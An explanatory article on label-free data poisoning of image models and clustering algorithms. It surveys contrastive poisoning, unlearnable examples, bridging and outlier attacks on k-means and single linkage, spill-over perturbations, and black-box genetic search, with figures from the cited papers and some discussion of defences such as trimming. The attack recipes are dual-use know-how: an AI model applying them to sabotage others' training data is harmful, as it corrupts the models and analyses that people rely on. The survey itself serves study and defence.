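# Label-free data poisoning: attacks on the cluster structure of training data

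## Learning features without labels, and what it means to poison them

Label-free data poisoning means altering training data, without using or changing class labels, so that a model trained on it learns features that fail on ordinary data. A class label is the tag a person attaches to an example, such as "cat" or "truck". Many current image models learn from pictures without labels. Similar pictures fall into groups, which a model can learn without being told what they are. Label-free attacks target this grouping.

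A company that scrapes photographs from the web could end up with a collection in which every photograph carries noise too faint for people to notice. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) tested this kind of noise on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. A model learned features from the altered photographs without labels. A classifier using those features sorted 44.9% of clean photographs into the correct class, against 91.8% with features learned from the unaltered collection. With random noise of the same strength, accuracy was still 90.4%, so the damage came from the design of the noise. Guessing would score 10%, so the poisoned features still held some information about the classes.

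### Features and the groups they form

A feature extractor, or encoder, is a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns an example into a list of numbers called its feature vector. Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing pictures because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes almost every pixel value, even though the picture is the same. A good extractor gives similar vectors to two photographs of dogs and very different vectors to a photograph of a dog and one of a truck.

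Learning features without labels is attractive because one extractor can serve many purposes. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe a family of image models from Meta, the largest of which has 6.7 billion parameters and outputs vectors of 4,096 numbers. They trained this model without human annotation, then froze it (left its weights fixed) and used the same features to classify images, detect objects and outline objects in a scene.

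Researchers usually measure the quality of such features with a linear probe. They freeze the extractor, train a linear classifier on the feature vectors of some labelled examples, and check its accuracy on clean test examples. A linear classifier only computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum, so high accuracy has to come from the features.

A weighted sum is enough because many methods scale every feature vector to length 1, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) points out that if a class occupies a compact cap on that sphere, a flat plane can separate the cap from everything else. A linear classifier separates classes with such planes. In ordinary flat space this may not be possible, since one group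 can sit in the middle of several others. If an attacker scatters or merges the groups on the sphere, the linear probe can no longer separate them.

The standard way to find groups in feature space without labels is k-means. The user picks a number of groups, k, and the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Place k centres, for instance on k randomly chosen feature vectors.
2. Assign every feature vector to its nearest centre.
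3. Move each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Writing $f(x_i)$ for the feature vector of example $x_i$ and $\mu_j$ for the centres, the procedure lowers the total squared distance

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\lVert f(x_i)-\mu_j\rVert^2 .$$

No step can raise this sum, so the algorithm converges, though not always to the best grouping. The groups depend entirely on the features, so an attacker who changes the features can change the groups. A few distant points can also shift a centre a long way, because each centre is an average.

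k-means also helps decide what large models train on. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts. They computed features for these with an earlier model, DINOv2, and ran k-means at five levels, from 200 million small clusters up to 25,000 broad ones. Sampling evenly across the clusters left 1,689 million images. In shortened training runs, a clustered selection beat the raw pool by 0.6 percentage points on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and by about 11 points on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Corrupted groups could therefore do harm at two stages, when an algorithm selects the data and when the model learns from it. The second of these has had far more study.

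### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive learning trains a feature extractor by comparing altered copies of photographs. The training program randomly alters each photograph twice, by cropping it, flipping it, shifting its colours or removing them. The two altered copies, called views, form a positive pair, and views of other photographs serve as negatives. Training makes the features of a positive pair more similar to each other and less similar to those of the negatives.

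The usual loss function is InfoNCE. In the form that Wang and Isola analyse, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{f(x)^{\top}f(y)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^{\top}f(y)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x_i^-)^{\top}f(y)/\tau}}\right].$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two views and $x_1^-,\dots,x_M^-$ are the negatives. All feature vectors have length 1, so the product $f(x)^{\top}f(y)$ is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences. The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner of $y$ out of $M+1$ candidates, so each photograph is in effect its own class.

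Suppose $\tau=0.5$ and there are 256 negatives. If the encoder gives every photograph the same vector, the true partner is indistinguishable from the negatives and the loss is $\log 257$, about 5.55. The loss is the same if all vectors are at right angles, including those of the positive pair. To reduce it to about 3.57, the encoder has to make the positive pair agree while keeping the negatives at right angles to it.

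Wang and Isola gave the two requirements names and measures. Alignment is how close the features of two views lie:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{\alpha}\right],\quad \alpha>0.$$

Uniformity is how evenly the features of all examples spread over the sphere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(z)\rVert^{2}}\right],\quad t>0,$$

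where $x$ and $z$ are independent draws from the data. Both are losses, so lower is better. With $t=2$, a pair of identical vectors adds 1 to the average inside the uniformity loss and a pair of opposite vectors adds about 0.0003.

The connection with InfoNCE is a theorem. As the number of negatives grows, the loss (minus $\log M$) converges to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\left[e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\right]\right].$$

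The left-hand term is smallest exactly when alignment is perfect. The right-hand term is smallest when the features are perfectly uniform, if the encoder can achieve that. The gap to the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. On a finite dataset no encoder can satisfy both perfectly, because perfect alignment gives all views of a photograph the same vector, and finitely many vectors cannot cover a sphere. Wang and Isola also trained encoders using only these two measures as the loss, and got results comparable to contrastive learning or better. So alignment and uniformity seem to capture most of what contrastive learning does.

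A loss that pushes every photograph away from every other still leaves photographs of dogs near each other. A common explanation is that heavy cropping and recolouring remove much of what makes a photograph unique. The encoder then has to match views by what remains, such as the shape of an ear, and other photographs of dogs show similar ears.

The method is open to attack because the InfoNCE loss has no term for what a photograph depicts. If faint added noise survives the cropping and recolouring, an encoder can match the two views by the noise alone, and the loss falls even though the encoder has not used the ear. An easy signal that lets an encoder satisfy the training objective without learning the real content is called a shortcut. Contrastive Poisoning, the attack behind the 44.9% figure above, works by adding such a signal.

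Two well-known variants add a momentum encoder, a second copy of the network whose weights follow a slow moving average of the first one's. MoCo (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*) uses it to fill a queue of features for comparison. BYOL (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*) drops negatives and trains the main network to predict the momentum encoder's features for the other view.

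DINOv3 belongs to the same broad family but isn't contrastive in the InfoNCE sense. It too has a slowly averaged teacher network, plus a separate term that spreads features within a batch. He, Zha and Katabi tested MoCo, BYOL and the simpler, single-encoder SimCLR on datasets of up to about 130,000 images. It is an open question whether their results hold for a training run as large as DINOv3's.

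### What the attacker changes and what the victim measures

In poisoning research, the attacker alters the data and the victim trains on it. In He, Zha and Katabi's formal setup, the attacker adds noise $\delta(x)$ to each example $x$ in a clean dataset $\mathcal{D}_c$ to produce a poisoned version $\mathcal{D}_p$. The victim trains a feature extractor $f_p$ on the poisoned data to minimize a contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$. The victim then freezes $f_p$ and fits a linear classifier $g_p$ to its features on some labelled dataset by minimizing cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for classifiers. The attack counts as strong if the combined model $g_p\circ f_p$ has low clean test accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test data.

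The attacker can change each pixel by at most the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, so $\lVert\delta(x)\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$. The common choice is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The attacker cannot change the victim's network, its starting weights or its training procedure, and often does not know them. The attacker therefore designs the noise on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's, and relies on it having a similar effect on the victim's model. How well the effect transfers has to be demonstrated for each attack.

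Studies differ in the data they use to train the linear probe, which makes their figures hard to compare. He, Zha and Katabi train it on clean examples, so a low score means the features are poor. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, assume the victim has only the poisoned data and trains the probe on it too. The score can then be low even when the features separate the poisoned examples well, because clean examples lie elsewhere in feature space.

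Attackers can also want different kinds of failure. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses these categories in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning:

- Indiscriminate poisoning, also called an availability attack, lowers accuracy across the board. An early example fed a spam filter "spam" messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail, until the filter began to block real messages.
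- Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a small number of chosen examples and leaves the rest alone.
- Backdoor poisoning plants a trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 attack, the attackers stuck a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The finished model worked normally until it saw the patch.

Most label-free work on images concerns indiscriminate poisoning. This is the easiest kind to notice because, as NIST observes, routine checks reveal a large drop in performance. Whether being easy to notice is a weakness depends on the attacker's goal.

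### Sabotage and data protection

A saboteur who wants someone else's model to fail can exploit the way developers now collect data. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) compares widely used pipelines that automatically select training data from billions of web images. LAION produced 5.85 billion image-text pairs by crawling web pages and keeping the pairs whose picture and caption matched according to an existing model. DINOv2's pipeline searched 1.2 billion web images for ones that resembled a trusted seed set. Such filters select images by how a model represents them, without establishing who made them or why. A saboteur can insert or modify some of the training data but rarely all of it, and a visible collapse in accuracy may lead the victim to throw the data out.

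A person protecting their data has a different goal, which is to keep others from profiting by training on their pictures without permission. Papers on the subject often cite Clearview AI, which scraped billions of personal photographs to build a face recognition service. To protect a picture, its owner can add faint noise intended to stop a model from learning the picture's real content. Researchers call the result an unlearnable example. An obvious collapse in the model's accuracy is a success for the owner, who also gets what they wanted if the scraper notices and discards the photographs.

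The usual terms fit this case poorly, since the "attacker" is a person protecting their own photographs and the "victim" is the company that took them. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead call the owner the protector and the scraper the adversary, though the mathematics is the same. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat intent as the main difference between unlearnable data and availability poisoning, and warn that the same tools could be used for malicious or anti-competitive purposes.

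The difference is who controls the data, and when. Owners can alter every picture they publish, but only before publishing it. After that, as Zhang and colleagues stress, the scraper can compress, resize or deliberately clean the pictures, and the owner cannot improve the noise. Owners also control only their own share of the scraper's dataset, and the size of that share matters a good deal. He, Zha and Katabi altered 100% of the training images by default, and when they altered only a tenth, accuracy stayed at 88.6%. They reply that many sensitive collections have few owners, so a hospital releasing x-rays, for example, can treat all of them. That seems fair for the hospital, but much less so for one person's holiday photographs on a large platform.

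### Error-minimizing noise, and three meanings of "label-free"

The best-known unlearnable examples do use labels, and the label-free methods grew out of them. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed error-minimizing noise, which solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}\big(f(x+\delta(x,y)),\,y\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

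$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}$ is the loss of an ordinary classifier $f$, and $y$ is now the label of $x$. The attacker minimizes this loss rather than maximizing it, alternating between training a surrogate classifier and adjusting the noise to reduce the classifier's errors further. When a victim later trains a model on the poisoned data, its error is close to zero almost from the start. Training adjusts a model to reduce its error, so little remains to make the model learn what the pictures show.

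The noise can be sample-wise, with a separate pattern for each picture, or class-wise, with one pattern for all pictures in a labelled class. Both versions need labels, because the loss compares the classifier's prediction with $y$. The noise in effect encodes the class, which makes it weak against a victim who trains without labels. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that contrastive learning can still extract useful features from data protected in this way, and He, Zha and Katabi found the same.

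Their own attack keeps the double minimization and replaces the classifier's loss with a contrastive one:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f;\,x+\delta(x)\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The label $y$ has disappeared from the formula. It is tempting to call the result label-free and leave it there, but the term covers separate conditions that often come apart:

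- The attacker has no labels and must design the noise from the pictures alone.
- The victim trains without labels, for example by contrastive learning.
- The labels stay as they were. NIST's term for poisoning in which the attacker has no control over the labels is "clean-label". The attacker may still have read every label and used it to design the noise.

An attack can meet one of these conditions and fail another, as the table shows. The table includes *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023), which uses the same noise for every example in a k-means cluster and is meant to work whatever labels the victim later assigns.

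| Attack | Attacker needs no labels | Aimed at a victim who trains without labels | Labels stay unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping (deliberately wrong labels) | No | No | No |
| Error-minimizing noise, Huang and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Contrastive Poisoning, class-wise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contrastive Poisoning, sample-wise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Unlearnable Clusters* | Yes | No, the victim adds its own labels | Yes |

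Contrastive Poisoning has two versions. One gives each picture its own noise and needs no labels. The class-wise version gives all pictures in a class the same noise pattern, so the attacker needs labels, which He, Zha and Katabi list among its limitations. Wang and colleagues describe the attack as needing no label information, but this is true only of the first version. An attacker without labels must build the noise on some other regularity in the data, such as the agreement between two views of one photograph or the groups that a clustering algorithm finds.

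## Attacks on clustering algorithms

The simplest label-free attack targets a victim who runs a clustering algorithm and uses the groups directly, with no feature learning. The attacker alters the data so that the algorithm groups it incorrectly. For example, security companies cluster malware (hostile software) by its behaviour and write detection rules for each group. They collect many samples with honeypots, machines they deliberately leave open to infection, so anyone who writes malware can add to the collection.

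Six points on a line can illustrate two ways of doing this. The points 0, 1 and 2 form one group, and 6, 7 and 8 form another.

Single-linkage clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between clusters by their closest members. Suppose the victim runs it on six points that form two groups on a line, one ending at 2 and the other starting at 6, and stops joining clusters when the smallest distance between them exceeds a cut distance of 2.5. Neighbours within each group are 1 apart, so they join, but the groups are 4 apart and remain separate clusters. If the attacker adds a point at 4, it is only 2 away from each group, so all seven points join into one cluster.

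The same point does no harm to k-means with k = 2, because it joins one of the groups and the six real points stay grouped as they were. To break k-means, the attacker adds a point at 100 instead. If 100 joins 6, 7 and 8, their centre moves to 30.25 and the total squared error is about 6,491. If 100 has its own centre, the six real points share the other centre, at 4, and the error is 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 58. The algorithm reaches this lower-error grouping in two rounds even when it starts from the correct centres. Single linkage with a fixed cut distance would have put 100 in its own cluster and left the two real groups unchanged.

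### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Ariu and colleagues, 2013) sets out a general formulation of attacks on clustering algorithms. It describes an attacker by what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

They study two goals. In poisoning, the attacker wants to make the whole clustering as bad as possible. In obfuscation, the attacker wants to hide particular samples inside an existing cluster without changing how the rest of the data is clustered. For example, a malware author might do this to make a new program pass for a member of another family.

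Both need a measure of how much a clustering has changed. Let $Y$ be a matrix with a row for each point and a column for each cluster, with a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster and 0 elsewhere. Then $YY^{\top}$ has a 1 wherever two points share a cluster, and the distance between two clusterings is

$$d_c(Y,Y')=\lVert YY^{\top}-Y'Y'^{\top}\rVert_F ,$$

the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Either attack on the six points puts nine pairs together that used to be apart. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the distance is $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.24.

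For poisoning, the attacker picks a set $A'$ of at most $m$ new points to solve

$$\max_{A'}\; d_c\big(\mathcal{C},\,f_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{D}\cup A')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{\text{lb}}\le a'\le x_{\text{ub}}\ \text{ for every } a'\in A',$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the clean clustering and $f_{\mathcal{D}}$ clusters everything but reports only the original points. The bounds confine the new points to a box, for instance the smallest one that contains the data. In the example, they would allow the point at 4 and forbid the one at 100. For obfuscation, the attacker minimizes the distance to a desired clustering instead, and can move each of the samples to be hidden by at most a distance $d_{\max}$.

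The attacker may know the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings, or only some of these. The experiments assume the attacker knows all four, so they measure the worst case.

### Bridging

No formula predicts how single-linkage clusters will change when someone adds a point, and trying every position is too slow. Biggio and colleagues noticed that the damage is greatest when the new point lies between two clusters that are fairly close together. They call such a point a bridge and credit the idea to earlier work by Dutrisac and Skillicorn.

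Single linkage records its merges in a tree. To get $k$ clusters, the victim cuts the top $k-1$ links of that tree, each of which joins two points. The attacker only has to consider $k-1$ positions, one between each pair. In the example there is one link, from 2 to 6, and the candidate is 4. The attacker can re-cluster the data once for each candidate and keep the best, or save time by estimating the effect. After adding a point, the attacker repeats the process with the new tree.

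The tests favored the victim by letting it cut the tree, after each added point, wherever the result came closest to the clean clustering. This would undo the attack on the six points, since a cut at 1.5 isolates the bridge and leaves both groups whole. Real data are less evenly spaced, so a cut low enough to undo the bridge also breaks up genuine clusters.

On an artificial two-dimensional dataset of 80 points, 20 added points raised the number of clusters from 4 to between 7 and 14, depending on the attack method. On 475 malware samples, 25 added points raised it from about 9 to between 20 and 25 with the better methods. On 990 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6 from the MNIST dataset, two added images (0.2% of the data) raised the number of clusters to the permitted maximum of 100. Ten added images split an original cluster into as many as 34 pieces.

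The attack split the digit clusters into pieces, but hardly any piece contained more than one digit. Biggio and colleagues had also picked the images closest to the average of each digit, so the clean clusters were tidier than usual. Adding random points didn't affect the malware or digit clusters, because the algorithm gave each point its own cluster. An attacker can design a point that lies between two groups, but a random point almost never does when each image has 784 pixels.

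Bridges also formed in the obfuscation test, where the attacker altered 100 images of the digit 3 to hide them among the 6s. With a moderate limit on the changes, the two clusters merged, although the altered images still looked like 3s. When the limit was raised, some of the 3s separated again because the images that had connected the two clusters had moved into the 6s. An attacker might therefore need to alter only a few samples to connect the rest. Attacks on semi-supervised learning, where a model spreads a few labels through unlabelled data, also use bridging.

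### Why one distant point can break k-means

Biggio and colleagues suggested that algorithms that compute averages, such as k-means, might resist poisoning better. This holds for the six points if the attacker must stay within their box, since no single point added between 0 and 8 changes how k-means groups the others, but it is badly wrong without that limit.

Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from its proper value. The median has a breakdown point of one half, but the average's approaches zero as the dataset grows, because one sufficiently distant point can move the average anywhere. A k-means centre is an average, and García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness and Outliers*, report that the breakdown point of k-means is zero for every dataset. The related k-medoids method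 uses plain distances instead of squared ones, which helps against moderate outliers, but a single very remote point still breaks it.

The example shows why. Merging two clusters of $n_1$ and $n_2$ points with centres $c_1$ and $c_2$ raises the squared error by a fixed amount,

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert^2 ,$$

which is 54 here. Leaving the outlier in the nearer cluster, at a distance $d$ from its centre, adds $\frac{n_2}{n_2+1}d^2$, which has no upper limit. Once the second cost exceeds the first, k-means gives the outlier its own centre and merges the real groups. In the example this happens as soon as the added point lies beyond about 15.5.

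Merging two clusters increases the sum of squared distances by more when the clusters are larger. With 1,000 points in each group and the same centres, merging adds 18,000, and a single outlier would have to lie about 134 from the nearer centre, rather than 8.5, to force the merge. A breakdown point of zero therefore assumes that the attacker can place an outlier as far away as necessary. Pixel values have a maximum, and two feature vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so on such data an attacker may need many outliers or another method.

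The breakdown point also has a limited view of the damage, because it concerns where the centres go and not which points belong together. Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, proposed a measure for individual clusters. It compares an original cluster $C$ with each new cluster $D$, ignoring any added points, by their Jaccard similarity:

$$\gamma(C,D)=\frac{|C\cap D|}{|C\cup D|}.$$

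$C$ dissolves if no new cluster has a similarity to it above 1/2. The dissolution point is the smallest share of added points that can cause this. When the six points merge, each original group has a similarity of 3/6 with the merged cluster, so both dissolve. If the groups had contained five and three points, the larger would have survived with a similarity of 5/8 and the smaller would have dissolved.

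By this standard, k-means with a fixed k again does badly. Single linkage does well on clearly separated data if the victim fixes the cut distance, and badly if the victim fixes the number of clusters. The good result is consistent with the bridging experiments because the number of points needed to join two clusters grows with the gap between them. With a cut distance of 2.5, joining clusters across a gap of 4 takes one point, while a gap of 24 would take nine. Hennig calls a method isolation robust if a limited number of added points cannot join clusters across an arbitrarily wide gap.

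One could reasonably object to calling the k-means result a failure, because a distant group of points may be a real cluster, and then giving it a centre is correct. Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, knows of no formal definition that separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster, and argues that even a cluster of one point isn't necessarily invalid. Much of the problem comes from fixing k. With k = 3, the point at 100 gets its own cluster and the two real groups stay separate.

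Some methods choose the number of clusters from the data. Hennig reports that one such method, which fits bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters and penalizes extra ones, keeps well-separated clusters intact even when a large share of the data are outliers. According to García-Escudero and colleagues, an attacker can then break the clustering only by adding points that bridge the gaps between clusters. However, the method can need a large number of small clusters to fit widely scattered outliers.

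### Moving one existing point

An attacker who cannot add points to a dataset may still control one that is already there. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) alters a single point so that other, unaltered points, which it calls spill-over points, change cluster.

The attacker takes two clusters, finds the point in the first closest to the centre of the second, and searches for the change to that point that most alters the clustering. The attacker needs only the data and the resulting clusters, and does not need to know the algorithm.

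For k-means, the argument that spill-over can happen is short. Let the first cluster have $n_1$ points and centre $c_1$. The attacker takes a point $x$ on the side facing the second cluster and moves it exactly onto that cluster's centre, $c_2$. The second centre stays put. The first cluster has lost a point on its near side, so its centre retreats to $c_1'$, where

$$c_1-c_1'=\frac{x-c_1}{n_1-1}.$$

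The boundary between the clusters lies halfway between the centres, so it retreats too. An untouched point $y$ changes sides if it was close enough to the old boundary, meaning that

$$\lVert y-c_2\rVert^2-\lVert y-c_1\rVert^2<\lVert c_1-c_1'\rVert^2+2\,\langle y-c_1,\;c_1-c_1'\rangle .$$

Such a point may not exist. The shift is also small in a large cluster. If $x$ was 10 units from the centre of a 200-point cluster, the centre moves by about 0.05 units.

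The k-means results fit this. Altering one point changed the cluster of two out of 140 wheat seeds in one dataset and five out of 400 recorded hand postures in another, counting the altered point. Ward clustering was more fragile. It builds a tree as single linkage does, but at each step it makes the merge that increases the squared error least. On small images of the digits 1 and 4, altering one of 363 images moved 24 of them to the other cluster, probably because changing a merge low in the tree can move a whole branch.

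To avoid suspicion, Chhabra and colleagues limit how far out the altered point can lie. They use Mahalanobis depth, which is high near the middle of a cluster and falls with distance from it, measured relative to the cluster's spread. For images, they compute the depth for each pixel separately and take the lowest value. The altered point must not be among the most outlying tenth of the data. Every altered image passed this test.

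Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, found that the altered digit images contained brightness values above the permitted maximum, so a simple range check would have caught some of them. Clipping these values to the valid range reduced the number of moved images from 24 to 21, and from 11 to 9 on MNIST images of 1 and 4. The attack still works after clipping, but the claim that the altered images escape notice needs qualifying.

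### Searching by trial and error

Many attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, which shows how a small change to the input affects the result. Clustering algorithms mostly have none, because a point belongs to one cluster until it suddenly belongs to another. Cinà and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, a form of trial and error that keeps and recombines good attempts. Their attacker has the data and can submit altered versions to the victim's algorithm, but doesn't know which algorithm it is. The search runs as follows:

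1. Start with one random noise pattern, confined to a chosen set of points and a maximum size.
2. Cluster the altered data and score the pattern by how little the result resembles the clean clustering, with a penalty for large noise and for many changed features.
3. Pick an earlier pattern, favouring those with good scores, and swap some of its entries into the latest one.
4. Add random noise to a few entries, set a few others to zero, and return to step 2.

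A theorem guarantees that the search eventually finds the best pattern with probability 1, but the main experiments stop after 110 attempts, and the guarantee is of little use for a run of that length. To speed up the search, the attacker also pushes all the noise towards the centre of the target cluster, which may exclude the best pattern.

In a test on 800 photographs of ankle boots and 800 of shirts, the attacker altered 8 to 480 of the boot photographs (1% to 60%). The clean and poisoned clusterings became steadily less similar as the noise grew, for k-means, Ward and spectral clustering (which groups points by a network of their similarities). The attack also worked on 1,600 photographs from three CIFAR-10 classes and on about 1,400 newsgroup posts on baseball and gun politics. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker altered feature vectors rather than pixels. A real attacker would still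 have to produce photographs with those features, which is harder.

Cinà and colleagues also repeated the spill-over experiments with half the maximum noise, again altering one point. The last two columns of the table give the number of points that changed cluster, averaged over 20 runs for the genetic search.

| Data | Algorithm | Points | Spill-over attack | Genetic search, half the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
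| Small digit images, 4 and 1 | Ward | 363 | 24 | 24 |
| Small digit images, 9 and 8 | Ward | 354 | 21 | 21 |
| MNIST, 4 and 1 | Ward | 400 | 11 | 9.1 |
| MNIST, 3 and 2 | Ward | 400 | 2 | 12 |
| Wheat seeds | k-means | 140 | 2 | 2 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 400 | 5 | 5 |

The counts are identical in four of the six cases. This suggests that the arrangement of the data limits the effect one point can have, and that a better search mainly reaches that limit with less noise.

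Such a search clusters the whole dataset again for every attempt. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for density-based algorithms, which form clusters from points with enough close neighbours and mark isolated points as noise. It attacks a popular one, HDBSCAN\*, using as a surrogate FISHDBC, an approximate version that can add new points without starting over. Sonic clusters the unaltered points once and saves the result. For each attempt, it then adds only the altered points, which are usually few.

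Sonic did about as much damage as the same kind of search run directly on HDBSCAN\*. With 1% of the data altered, it was on average 27 times faster for 4,000 MNIST images and 84 times faster for CIFAR-10. With 10% altered, it was 8 to 10 times faster for MNIST and 22 times faster for CIFAR-10. Sonic is less general, however, because the attacker must know the target algorithm and have an incremental algorithm to stand in for it.

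Villani and colleagues then tested the altered data on other algorithms. They measured damage by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two clusterings agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. They used MNIST and a set of newsgroup posts, but both results tables have the same caption, so it isn't clear which dataset each table covers. In one test, altering 1% of the points reduced the score to 0.15 for HDBSCAN\*, 0.07 for the related DBSCAN\* and 0.04 for single linkage. Scores for Ward, complete and average linkage stayed at 0.99 or above.

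This looks like bridging again, because Sonic pushes altered points towards their nearest neighbours in the other cluster, and the algorithms that collapsed are the ones that join clusters through chains of close neighbours. The other three algorithms also fell to 0.69 on the same data when 10% of the points were altered and the noise was stronger.

### Trimming, and points that evade it

The standard way to handle outliers is to exclude them. Trimmed k-means follows the ordinary algorithm, except that in each round it excludes the share $\alpha$ of points farthest from their nearest centre before computing the new centres. The victim chooses $\alpha$ in advance.

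If the victim trims one point in seven, this removes the point at 100 and the squared error returns to 4. For clearly separated clusters, García-Escudero and colleagues put the breakdown point of trimmed k-means at about $\alpha$, the trimmed fraction, compared with zero without trimming. No method can have a breakdown point above the smallest cluster's share of the data, because a tight group of that many added points attracts a centre more strongly than the real cluster does.

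A victim who raises $\alpha$ for safety therefore risks losing real groups. García-Escudero and colleagues give an example with 200 old Swiss banknotes, half of them forged. Trimming 8% separated the genuine notes from the forgeries well, but the 16 trimmed notes included 15 forgeries with a pattern of their own. An investigator might find those 15 the most interesting notes in the set. Hennig concludes that the user cannot settle such cases from the data alone and has to decide, for instance, how small a group can be and still count as a cluster.

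Points inside the range of the data are harder to remove. The bridge at 4 is the average of the six real points, so a filter that looks for values far from the average would flag it last. Trimmed k-means would find it, since it lies 3 from either centre and the real points lie at most 1 from theirs, but k-means was not vulnerable to that point. Victims often choose single linkage or a density-based method because their clusters are long or irregular, and in such clusters distance from a centre is a poor guide to which points are out of place. HDBSCAN\* and DBSCAN\* can label points as noise, but this did not protect them from Sonic.

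The attacker in the spill-over argument goes further and moves the point onto the centre of another cluster. Trimmed k-means discards the points farthest from a centre, so it would discard this point last.

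## Noise assigned by cluster instead of by class

An attacker can also run a clustering algorithm on their own pictures and use the groups to design noise. The victim doesn't have to cluster anything, and only collects the altered pictures, labels them and trains an ordinary classifier. The attacker wants that classifier to fail on clean pictures whatever labels the victim chose. Jiaming Zhang, Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed this attack (UC) in *Unlearnable Clusters*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023.

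### Why new labels defeat label-based noise

Class-wise error-minimizing noise adds one pattern to all pictures of dogs and another to all pictures of cats. It fails when the victim's labels are finer than the attacker's or cut across them. If the victim wants to tell spaniels from terriers, for example, both breeds carry the dog pattern, so the classifier has to learn what the breeds look like. Merged labels are less of a problem for the attacker. A classifier that only separates animals from vehicles can still use the dog pattern, because every picture that carries it shows an animal.

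"Unlearnable Clusters" calls the setting label-agnostic when the attacker knows neither the victim's labels nor how many classes there will be. People who post photographs are usually in this position, since a scraper can decide how to use the pictures after collecting them.

To demonstrate the problem, the team made noise for CIFAR-10 with four existing methods, all of which worked very well when the attacker and the victim used the same labels. But when the team designed the noise from the labels that an ImageNet classifier predicted for the same pictures, a victim using the real CIFAR-10 labels could train a good model again.

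The team also plotted in three dimensions the features that a classifier learned from pictures with label-based noise. Some classes had shrunk into tight clumps, and many altered pictures lay far from where clean ones would be. *Unlearnable Clusters* describes this as a loss of "discrepancy", meaning variety within a class, and of "uniformity", meaning that the altered data stay close to the clean data. Wang and Isola instead use "uniformity" to mean the even spread of features over the sphere. If noise rotated all the feature vectors by the same angle, Wang and Isola's uniformity loss would not change, because the distances between the vectors would stay the same, but uniformity in the UC team's sense would be lost because the altered data would have moved away from the clean data.

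### How the attack works

The attack replaces the labelled classes with clusters and gives each cluster one noise pattern:

1. Feed every clean picture to a surrogate model and record its feature vector. The default surrogate is ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet.
2. Run k-means on the vectors to get $p$ clusters $C_1,\dots,C_p$ with centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_p$. The default is $p=10$.
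3. For cluster $i$, start a new noise generator, a network that turns random input $\sigma$ into a noise pattern $\delta_i$.
4. Limit the pattern to 16/255 per pixel value and add it to every picture in the cluster.
5. Measure how far the features of these pictures lie from the centre of the next cluster, and adjust the generator to shorten the distance.
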